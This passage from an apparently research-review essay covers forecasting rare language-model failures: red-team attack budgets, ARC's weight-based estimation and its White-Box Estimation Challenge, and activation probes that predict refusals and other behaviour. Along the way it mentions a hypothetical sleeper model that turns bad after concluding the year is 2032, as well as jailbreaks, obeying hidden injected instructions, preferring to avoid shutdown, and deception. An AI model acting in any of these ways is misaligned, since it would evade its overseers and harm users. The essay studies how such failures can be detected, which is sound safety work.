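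The trigger example required no distribution shift. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, but they note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment from the other types, and the typical forecast error rose from a factor of nearly 60 to about 5,000.

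The slope of the line depends on which model writes the prompts. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed attack budget on prompts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or on a larger number from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the worst-query risk rose faster with Sonnet's prompts, but Haiku was still the better choice because it could write ten times as many. Across 223 settings, choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better in more settings. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

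Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the prompts that users send. This would help with gradual changes, but it could miss a sudden one, such as the change in Hilton's hypothetical model, which behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. Their training method repeatedly divides a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the highest leak probability. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts left the models replying mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left nearly all ordinary answers normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Both versions require scores for a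 deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so they would probably not correct the forecast for a trigger phrase missing from that set.

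## Estimating average outputs from the weights alone

The methods described so far all start by running the model, so they can fail on kinds of input that those runs left out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate a model's average behaviour from its weights, before running it.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how these estimates would be used in training. Developers would build a catastrophe detector to serve as the grader. Training would adjust the model to lower the rate of catastrophic answers over an input distribution D, while a second process searched for input distributions that raise it. Each adjustment needs a new estimate of the rate, which sampling can't supply if catastrophes are very rare.

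### Deduction and induction

Suppose someone studies the detector and finds that it flags an answer only when the answer meets three separate conditions. Suppose they also work out from the model and D that the conditions are independent, and that each has a probability of 10^-6. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

Direct sampling would need about 10^18 answers to find a single case. ARC points out that one could instead measure each condition separately, with about three million samples in total. This gives only a rough figure, because a million samples contain one success on average. Estimating each condition's probability to within about 10% would take 300 million samples in total, and the product of these estimates would have an error of about 17%. Direct sampling would need more than 10^19 samples for the same accuracy.

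This shortcut depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10^-6, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. Quadratic Logit Decomposition assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, whereas ARC wants to derive independence from how the network works.

One of ARC's examples shows how a mechanistic estimate can differ from one based on sampling. Each whole number has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value of the numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate could start from the presumption that the two values are equally common and unrelated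 from one number to the next. The unchecked numbers then have an expected total of zero, whatever the 1,000 results were, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 4 × 10^-8. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better.

The same reasoning can go badly wrong if a network always returns 1 but a simple calculation suggests an average of 0. Checking 100 of the 2^n possible inputs raises the mechanistic estimate only to 100/2^n, while sampling correctly gives 1. ARC accepts this result for an estimator that has no explanation of why the output is always 1, but believes that a short explanation must exist.

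ARC concedes that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". "No random sampling" is only a rule of thumb, because an estimator may choose at random which inputs to check as long as it doesn't generalise from them. The definition matters because ARC's main conjecture is that a mechanistic estimator can always do as well as sampling. Without the word "mechanistic", the conjecture would be trivially true, because sampling itself would count as an estimator.

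### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let f(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a further input called the context. The goal is to estimate m(c), the average of f(c, x) over x. Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

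The principle says that every network architecture has an estimator G, and that every choice of weights has an explanation π no longer than roughly the weights themselves. For every ε, they must satisfy three requirements:

- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − m(c))²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x f(c, x)].
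- G is mechanistic.

The context prevents the explanation from simply including the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. With a context of 100 bits there are about 10^30 averages, too many to list in an explanation of the permitted length. The explanation has to describe the network in a way that helps with contexts chosen after it is written. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts because a context could itself be a program for the network to run, and no explanation written beforehand would help with the hardest programs.

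ARC's reason for believing the principle is that a systematic departure from a simple estimate must have a cause. Suppose a logical circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple calculation says that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true share is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, as in this small example:

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃).

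The simple calculation, called mean propagation, treats the brackets as independent and gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets. Given an explanation that includes this overlap, the estimator could correct for it without running the circuit.

The output might instead depend on only ten of the bits and be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, for no deeper reason. The explanation would identify those bits, and the estimator would check all 1,024 combinations. If it had time for only 512, it could assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error would then be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Cases like this are why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because they contain more structure, but this has not been established.

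Because an explanation is only useful if someone can find it, ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training itself. ARC thinks that avoiding catastrophe would be worth doubling the computation.

The estimator would have to accept the explanation without verifying it. A training process might try many random sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm could report this, but it could not give a short proof. ARC estimates that verifying the explanations would make the estimator slower by a factor of roughly the model's size, which it considers impractical.

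### One ReLU unit by hand

ARC's most developed estimators are for networks with random weights, and they do not require an explanation of how the network works. They summarise the values at each layer with a limited set of numbers and calculate how the next layer changes those numbers.

Start with a single ReLU unit whose input Z follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit outputs max(0, Z), and its average output is

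∫ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, with z running from 0 to ∞.

The average of Z² is 1, and half of that comes from positive values, so the average squared output is 1/2. The variance of the output is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. If the input instead has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of the given point.

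Now suppose a layer has two units, one receiving x and the other −x, where x is again standard normal. Their outputs are a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), each with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Because a and b are never both positive, their product is always zero, and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159.

A unit in the next layer computes max(0, a − b). If we pass on only the means and variances, a − b seems to have mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, which gives an average output of 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329. If we also pass on the covariance, the variance becomes 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the average output is 0.399, which is exactly right because a − b equals x.

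Another unit computes max(0, a + b). Since a + b equals |x|, which is never negative, the unit's true average output is the mean of the sum, 0.798. The sum's variance is 0.682 − 2 × 0.159, or about 0.363. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives an average output of 0.824, which is too high because 9% of the normal curve's area lies below zero.

The next number to pass on is the third cumulant, κ₃, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a normal distribution and 0.218 for |x|. The first correction to the average is

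−κ₃ · μ · φ(μ/σ)/(6σ³) ≈ −0.022,

which lowers the estimate from 0.824 to 0.802 and the error from 3.3% to 0.5%.

Errors can be much larger for rare events. The true probability that |x| exceeds 3 is 0.27%, but a normal curve with the same mean and variance as |x| gives 0.013%, about 20 times too low.

### Passing cumulants through the layers

Cumulant propagation applies this procedure to every unit in a network. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution, including ones that involve several units together. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed a version that can track cumulants up to any chosen order K. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple networks in which each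 layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a function such as ReLU. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution. For independent standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is zero.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step introduces no error of its own, because cumulants follow simple rules under addition and multiplication by constants.
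3. Approximate the ReLU by a sum of polynomials chosen to fit well under a normal distribution, and use it to calculate the cumulants of the outputs up to order K.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for each layer, and report the means at the end.

The third step introduces the error. If the inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ to two units are jointly normal, the covariance of the units' outputs is a sum over powers of the covariance of their inputs:

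Cov(output i, output j) = Σ (1/k!) · αₖ(i) · αₖ(j) · Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)^k, with k running from 1 to infinity.

The coefficients α depend on the ReLU and on each unit's mean and variance. In a random network with n units per layer, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n. At a width of 256 this is about 0.06, and its cube is about 0.0002, so the later terms contribute little. But the variance of a single unit and the powers of that variance do not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate method for terms that involve the same unit more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

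The computation grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order entries, 16.8 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order entries, although many are duplicates. When working to third order or higher, Wu and colleagues store the highest order in a compressed form, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n.

### Results for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the compressed version needs about n/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε², whereas sampling needs about n²/ε². At a large enough width, the compressed version therefore needs fewer operations by a factor proportional to n. The proof applies on average over random weights, and it requires polynomial activation functions and an ε² of at most about 1/n².

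They also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using 17 billion samples to find the true averages. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC says in its summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that its programs often take longer to run than sampling because it made no serious attempt to optimise them.

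The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that its average output became the probability that a certain value exceeds 3. Their calculation used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 forward passes. With that much arithmetic, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. The calculation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it still beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. This is good evidence that deduction can estimate the probability of events too rare to sample, but the event tested was one number crossing a threshold in an untrained network.

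Depth makes the estimate harder because each layer's cumulants are calculated from the previous layer's approximate ones. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers of width n, the squared error relative to the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. If so, the calculation works well when the network is much wider than deep. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

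### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened this problem to outsiders in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first prize round used random ReLU networks of width 256 and depth 32. Entrants had to estimate the average output of every unit within a budget of 2.72 × 10^11 operations per network, enough for about 65,000 ordinary forward passes. The score was the mean squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, with any share below 10% counted as 10%.

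As of early October 2026, the challenge has no final results, because the second round accepts entries until 17 October. In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers said that they were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks, and that the best-performing Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

Published descriptions of the entries support this. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed them with the help of a language model. These are scores from the public leaderboard, where lower is better:

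| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Leading entry, method unpublished | 1.8 × 10^-8 |
| Sampling at chosen points | 8.6 × 10^-8 |
| Sampling at chosen points, with a calculated correction | 9.1 × 10^-8 |
| Ordinary random sampling | 6.5 × 10^-7 |
| Best sampling-free entry in the survey | 1.65 × 10^-6 |

*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by the participant skibidi toilet (2026), describes the second entry in the table. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every output. The average output is therefore a known constant, 15.98, times the average over inputs of length 1, so only the input's direction needs to be sampled. The entry uses 66,048 directions, spaced so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five. The estimator in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard,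 2026) used a similar set of directions and scored 4.2 times better than random sampling.

These entries use some deduction. Skibidi toilet calculates the first layer's means and the second layer's variances exactly, then corrects the samples to match. But the participant estimates that polynomials up to degree five account for only about 36% of the variation in the output. For the rest, the method assumes the chosen directions are representative, which ARC would count as induction.

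Cumulant propagation did badly on these deep networks. Skibidi toilet reports that it had a squared error of 7.2 × 10^-6 with three times the whole budget, while the sampling entry reached 2.6 × 10^-7 with 41% of the budget. The best sampling-free entry in the survey, from Team Puffi, approximated fourth-order cumulants with less compute. According to jamesrahenry, its error was 77% lower than that of third-order propagation and 48% lower than that of fourth-order propagation, and it used about 1/200 of the compute of fourth-order propagation. Its error was still about eight times that of sampling at chosen points on the same networks.

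The survey also reports that one participant gave a calculation the true means and covariances at every layer, leaving only the error from treating the values as normally distributed. It would have scored about 5.5 × 10^-8, better than the published sampling entries but three times worse than the leader. More accurate means and covariances would therefore help a lot, but beating the leader would also require a better description of the distribution's shape.

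Nobody outside the contest can yet say whether the leading entry sampled inputs or deduced the average outputs from the weights. The published descriptions also cover only a selective set of entries. An earlier part of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a participant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions were ahead of their own and that almost all of those 864 were undocumented.

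The result counts against ARC's expectation for networks of this shape, but it is less informative about wider ones. The depth was 1/8 of the width in Phase 1, compared with 1/64 in Wu and colleagues' successful tests with four hidden layers. For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16, which also gives 1/64, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If such methods still lose to sampling, the case for them will be considerably weaker. The contest also tests only average outputs, which sampling measures well, and not rare events, where Wu and colleagues found the largest advantage over sampling.

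ARC will award a separate prize for ideas. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. An entry that uses no sampling could therefore win this prize without a leading score.

### What changes when a network is trained

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the starting case, since every network begins with random weights. The next step would be to update the estimate after each small change that training makes to the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder.

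Training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose a and b are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and c = a × b. Every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero, but all three variables equal 1 with probability 1/4 instead of the 1/8 that full independence would give. A third-order cumulant captures this. If training linked 20 units in the same way, so that one always equalled the product of the other 19, only a cumulant of order 20 would show it. A layer of 256 units has about 10^29 sets of 20 units, so a method could not check them all and would need an explanation of which set matters.

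Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16 units per layer, using averages calculated by cumulant propagation instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights moved away from random values.

ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer of random weights and a trained second layer. The plan is to approximate the network by a polynomial and store its coefficients in the explanation. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients while the network is being trained. The cumulants of the output are then an infinite sum of terms calculated from the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but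 not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete method. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key challenge.

ARC's AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks released in 2026, shows how early this work is. Some of the networks read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. ARC considered that it more or less fully understood one with 32 weights, which reads three numbers, but despite substantial effort it did not fully understand one with 432 weights, which reads ten. Leading language models have billions of times as many weights. ARC's method does not require a person to understand the network, only an algorithm that can use an explanation of it. But someone still has to work out what such explanations should contain, and this was already difficult for the network with 432 weights.

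Language models also reuse the same weights for every token they write. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly, to be much harder than ordinary random networks because reusing weights can produce complicated structure by chance. Calculating average behaviour over whole answers would probably be hard for the same reason.

### Real prompts have no formula

In all these results, the inputs follow a normal distribution or another simple rule. ARC accepts that nobody can deduce facts about real inputs, such as how often people ask for help with homework, so it proposes to learn the input distribution from samples but to analyse the model mechanistically. It treats them differently because training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to deceive them, whereas nobody has optimised the world in this way.

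Fitting a distribution to samples and calculating the rate from it can work well if the form of the distribution is known. Suppose an input follows a normal distribution with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and the behaviour occurs whenever the input exceeds 3. If the mean is actually 0, the true rate is 0.135%. With 10,000 samples, counting the cases above 3 gives a relative error of about 27%. Estimating the mean from the same samples and then calculating the probability of exceeding 3 gives an error of about 3%.

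The improvement depends on knowing that the distribution is normal. If a few inputs came from another source and always triggered the behaviour, the samples could miss them and the calculated rate would be wrong. A small test can miss a rare trigger phrase in the same way.

The distribution of real prompts has no known formula, but a generative model could approximate it. ARC suggests taking a network that turns random noise into realistic inputs and treating it as part of the network under study. A mechanistic method could then account for a trigger phrase that appeared in no sample, provided the generator gave the phrase roughly the right probability. ARC says it has spent very little time on such problems, although it now sees them as a series of specific technical questions.

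## Forecasting an answer from activations before it is written

Forecasting the answer to a particular prompt doesn't require a formula for real prompts in general, because the prompt itself is available. A language model processes the whole prompt before writing anything. If the resulting activations indicate how the answer is likely to turn out, a probe could use them to estimate the elicitation probability e(x) before the model writes the first word.

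Forecasting an answer from activations would help most with models that reason at length before they answer, because the exact probability of their final answer is infeasible to compute. A probe trained on examples estimates that probability instead.

### How to build a pre-answer probe

The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a set of prompts and put some aside for the final test.
2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt and let the grader mark those that show the behaviour. The share that do is an estimate of e(x).
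3. Run the model over each prompt alone, and save the activations of one layer at the prompt's last token.
4. Fit a formula that turns these activations into the estimated share.
5. Compare the formula's forecasts with the results for the prompts put aside.

The formula is usually a logistic regression. If h is the list of activations, the forecast is

p̂ = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where w contains one weight per activation and b is a constant. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b = −0.3, the sum in the exponent is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8 and the forecast is 69%. A real layer might have 4,096 activations per token. That is enough to fit accidental patterns in a few thousand prompts, so only the results on new prompts count.

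Fitting chooses w and b to minimise the average of

−[y · ln p̂ + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p̂)],

where y is the share observed in the second step. For a group of similar prompts, this penalty is lowest when p̂ equals their average share. The probe can therefore learn probabilities even from one answer per prompt. If 1,000 similar prompts each have a 30% chance of a refusal, about 300 of the answers will be refusals, and the best single forecast for the group is 0.3.

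*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) tested such probes on Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing between two options. One question was whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit bone or break it down. The model's explanation began with "Osteoclasts", which doesn't reveal its choice, and only later mentioned breaking down bone. The probe had to forecast the choice before the model wrote any of the explanation.

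The probes did better than chance on all eight sets of multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy varied widely. On one reading-comprehension set, activations from the first quarter of the question were almost useless, and accuracy rose sharply near the last tokens of the prompt. Probes on early layers always performed poorly. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough, and probes for larger models were more accurate.

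### What a conformal guarantee covers

If wrong forecasts are harmful, a probe should make a forecast only when it is likely to be right. Ashok and May use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's confidence scores into an error rate for new cases.

The method starts with 99 labelled prompts that were not used to train the probe. Each gets a score equal to one minus the probability the probe assigned to what the model actually did, so a high score means a bad forecast. If a new prompt comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so there is a 90% chance that it is not one of the ten highest. The cut-off is therefore the 90th lowest of the 99 known scores. For the new prompt, the method lists every behaviour whose score would not exceed the cut-off. At least 90% of the time, this list will include what the model actually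 does.

This holds for any probe, because a bad one leaves more behaviours on the list. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 prompts is equally likely. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the probe would violate this condition.

The 90% is an average over all prompts, including those for which the list rules nothing out. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, and the list contains both for 80% of prompts. Those lists are always right, so even if half of the remaining lists are wrong, the overall rate is still 90%. Someone who acts only on the lists that name a single behaviour would then be wrong half the time.

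The February 2025 version of the paper sets the threshold differently, by directly targeting the accuracy of clear forecasts. The probe gives a forecast only if its confidence reaches q, the lowest value at which at least 90% of such forecasts were right on a validation set. Otherwise the model answers as usual. This target is more useful, but the ranking argument doesn't prove that new forecasts will meet it. If 20 validation forecasts reach the threshold and 18 are right, the exact 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from 68% to 99%, and choosing the lowest threshold that passes makes it more likely that the threshold passed by chance. When Ashok and May forecast whether answers would follow a required JSON format, as few as 84% of the clear forecasts were right.

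The share of prompts that received a clear forecast depended heavily on the behaviour:

| Behaviour to forecast | Prompts with a clear forecast |
|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | 15% and 44% (two datasets) |
| Choice between two options | 37% on average |
| Breaking the JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Low confidence in the answer | About 4% |

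The probes can also save computation. On 27 classification datasets, Ashok and May used the forecast in place of a written answer whenever it was clear. This avoided 65% of the forward passes on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Probes trained on other datasets of the same kind were less reliable, reducing accuracy by an average of 2.3 points.

In the abstract of its later NeurIPS version, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* claims "provable bounds" on the error and reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. To interpret that figure, readers also need to know what share of harmless prompts the system stops, because stopping every prompt would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

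### Resampling along a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examines when the outcome is settled in four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

The study covered six behaviours. Three involved a choice between two options: taking a smaller reward sooner, seeking wealth, and preferring to avoid shutdown. The other three involved free text: helping with a harmful request, obeying an instruction hidden in other material, and siding with a user most readers thought was in the wrong.

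With ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and the behaviour. These shares would rise with more answers per prompt, as would the label changes that Larsen counted. When a prompt can produce both outcomes, nobody can reliably forecast from the prompt alone which one will occur, only how likely each is.

Kortukov and colleagues cut each answer after every sentence and let the model complete it ten times from that point to see how this probability changes. The share of completions that show the behaviour estimates its probability at that stage of the reasoning. In one example, the model helped with a harmful request 70% of the time after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after one that began "Alright, so I need to". A gap of this size could easily be chance with ten completions of each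 opening, but probably isn't with 30, the number that the paper's appendix gives for this model. However, the researchers may have chosen the example for its contrast.

Resampling takes a lot of computation. An answer with 50 sentences requires 500 completions, and ten such answers to one prompt require 5,000. For each model and behaviour, the procedure took between 4 and 40 hours on one to four graphics processors. It is useful for examining a failure after it happens, but a company could not run it on every conversation.

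Kortukov and colleagues therefore trained probes to estimate the same probabilities from the activations at the end of each sentence. They used 100 prompts for training and another 100 for testing. The probes correctly identified whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, with the best result for refusals. Their accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

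These scores probably overstate how well the probes predict a behaviour ahead of time, because the test data include sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible. The test is also small, because it uses only a hundred prompts and sentences from the same prompt are not independent. If each prompt counts as one observation, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

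### How much of the error is noise in the labels

The probes' estimates were off by 0.2 to 0.3 on average for the multiple-choice behaviours and typically by 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-text ones. In every case this was much better than always guessing the average of the dataset. But the labels contain errors too, because each comes from a small number of completions. With ten completions and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error of a label is

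√(0.5 × 0.5/10) ≈ 0.16.

The average absolute error is a little smaller, about 0.12. Even a probe that always gave the true probability would therefore seem to be off by about 0.12 on average in such cases. This apparent error falls to 0.07 when the true probability is 0.9, and disappears at 0 and 1.

Label noise may make some of the free-text probes look about half as accurate as they are. This rough estimate assumes that the probe's errors and the label noise are independent and roughly normal, so their variances add. An apparent average error of 0.15 then corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19. Removing label noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 leaves about 0.10, or an average error of 0.08. The same correction lowers an apparent error of 0.25 only to about 0.22, so label noise explains little of the error on the multiple-choice behaviours.

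These corrections are the largest possible because they assume every true probability is 0.5. The noise would also be smaller for the model with 30 completions per label, where the standard error is at most 0.09.

Noise also limits the accuracy of yes-or-no forecasts. If a behaviour's true probability is 0.6, the correct forecast is that it is more likely than not. But in a sample of ten completions, more than five will show the behaviour only 63% of the time, so the label will contradict the correct forecast the other 37% of the time. Collecting more completions only for the test prompts would show how accurate the probes are, even if the training labels stayed noisy.

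### Features that predict and features that detect

Researchers often train probes on text that already shows a behaviour. A probe trained on refusals, for example, might respond to the apologies in them. Kortukov and colleagues call such patterns detection features, and distinguish them from prediction features, which indicate what the model is likely to do later.

A probe trained only on activations from final answers was considerably worse at forecasting the outcome from early reasoning than one trained on activations from all sentences. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and almost vanished in the final answer. A developer who wants warnings before an answer should therefore not rely on a probe trained only on final answers.

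Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent future behaviour separately from behaviour already in the text. Another explanation is that reasoning and final answers are different kinds of writing. A probe fitted to one might give estimates for the other that are uniformly too high or too low, even if both rely on the same pattern. Refitting only the constant b on reasoning sentences would help tell these explanations apart.

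A second experiment gives better evidence that the forecasts contain information about what the model will write. At each step, the model writes ten candidates for the next sentence, and a slightly more complex probe selects the one with the highest or lowest forecast. Without selection, the smallest model chose the smaller, earlier reward in 46% of its answers. This rose to 89% when the probe selected the highest forecasts and fell to 5% when it selected the lowest. The effect was sometimes much smaller. In gpt-oss-20b, selecting against wealth-seeking answers reduced their share only from 7.7% to 6.3%.

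All ten candidate sentences follow the same prompt and earlier reasoning. A forecast based only on that shared text would rate them equally and change nothing, so the probes must also respond to differences between the candidates. A classifier applied to the text of the candidates might do this too.

### Forecasting the activations of the answer

All the probes described so far need a separate set of labels for each behaviour. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) instead forecast the activations the model will have while it writes the answer. Any number of behaviour probes can then use the same forecast.

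Their main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B and 500,000 training prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled four answers to each prompt and averaged one layer's activations over the tokens of each answer, which gives 4,096 numbers per answer. Some of their forecasting models, which they call metamodels, predict only the average of these numbers over possible answers. Others predict the whole distribution, so one can sample simulated answer activations without generating any text.

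They measured the forecasts of the average by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast)/(squared error of always predicting the overall average).

A neural network scored 0.87 on new prompts from the same collection, compared with 0.78 for a linear formula that used only the last token of the prompt. Without further training, the network scored 0.73 on WeirdChat, a catalogue of prompts that draw unexpected behaviour, and 0.68 on IFEval, a set of prompts with strict instructions about form.

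The predicted distributions were too wide, with 1.3 to 1.5 times the observed variance on the chatbot conversations and 1.5 to 2.0 times on the other two datasets. One likely reason is that they include both the chance variation in the model's answers to a prompt and the uncertainty in the metamodel's estimate of the average answer. This is a problem for someone who wants to know how often the same prompt will cause a failure, because the forecast doesn't separate the two.

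The metamodels did better at ranking prompts by how much their answers vary, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.83. This did not hold for another model, Gemma 4 12B, where the predicted variance was more than twice the observed variance and one of the two methods could barely distinguish prompts that draw varied answers from those that don't.

He and Jiralerspong tested whether the forecasts help to predict behaviour by training probes on real answer activations and applying them to forecast ones. They added some WeirdChat prompts to the metamodels' training data and ran the test on 532 new ones. For each of four groups of behaviours, including deception and self-harm, the neural network's forecasts gave better predictions than a probe applied to the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small.

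The forecast is calculated from the prompt's activations and can't contain any information that they lack, so the gain probably comes from the extra training data. A direct probe learns only from labelled answers, whereas a metamodel can learn from 500,000 prompts whose answers nobody has graded.

Averaging activations over all tokens also loses information. If an answer of 2,000 tokens contains 50 tokens of dangerous instructions, those tokens contribute only 2.5% of the average. He and Jiralerspong suggest forecasting how the activations change through an answer, which might preserve such details.

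### Whether the signal describes the prompt or the model

In a further experiment, He and Jiralerspong used the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the answer activations of two newer ones. These are the R² values of the neural network after training on 100,000 prompts:

| Model that answers | Forecast from its own activations | Forecast from Qwen2.5's activations |
|---|---|---|
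| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.846 | 0.819 |

Google developed Gemma 4 separately from Qwen2.5, with a different vocabulary and different training, so Qwen2.5's activations can't contain a plan for Gemma's answer. They can represent the prompt's subject, language and requested format, which affect how any capable model will answer. The metamodel learns from Gemma's past answers how Gemma responds to each kind of prompt. Most of the signal in these forecasts is therefore probably information about the prompt.

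This does not show that the same is true of every behaviour. R² mostly reflects large differences, such as whether answers are about cooking or programming. A tendency to deceive might account for a tiny part of the variation between answers and still depend on details of one model. Repeating the WeirdChat behaviour test with Qwen2.5's activations would be more informative, but He and Jiralerspong do not report doing so.

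The same doubt applies to Ashok and May's refusal results. They gave the model a mixture of malicious and harmless requests and instructed it to refuse the malicious ones, so a probe that only recognised malicious requests would predict most refusals. Anthropic has trained linear probes of this kind, which classify prompts from the activations of the model they protect, without using any of its output.

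Suppose half of the prompts are harmful requests, which the model refuses 95% of the time, and half are ordinary ones, which it refuses 5% of the time. A classifier that only detects whether a request is harmful will predict refusals with 95% accuracy. Yet it can't tell which harmful requests the model will help with, which developers most need to know. Measuring accuracy on the harmful requests alone would not reveal the problem, because it would also be 95%. A developer can detect it by checking whether the classifier predicts a refusal for every harmful request.

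Several comparisons could show how much the model's own activations add:

- A classifier could learn from the same labels but read only the text of the prompt. It might use word counts, or be a small language model trained for the task.
- For reasoning models, the classifier should also read the reasoning written so far, since a sentence such as "I should decline this" makes the outcome fairly clear to any reader.
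- Both classifiers should face groups of prompts on the same subject that draw different behaviour, so that recognising the subject is not enough.

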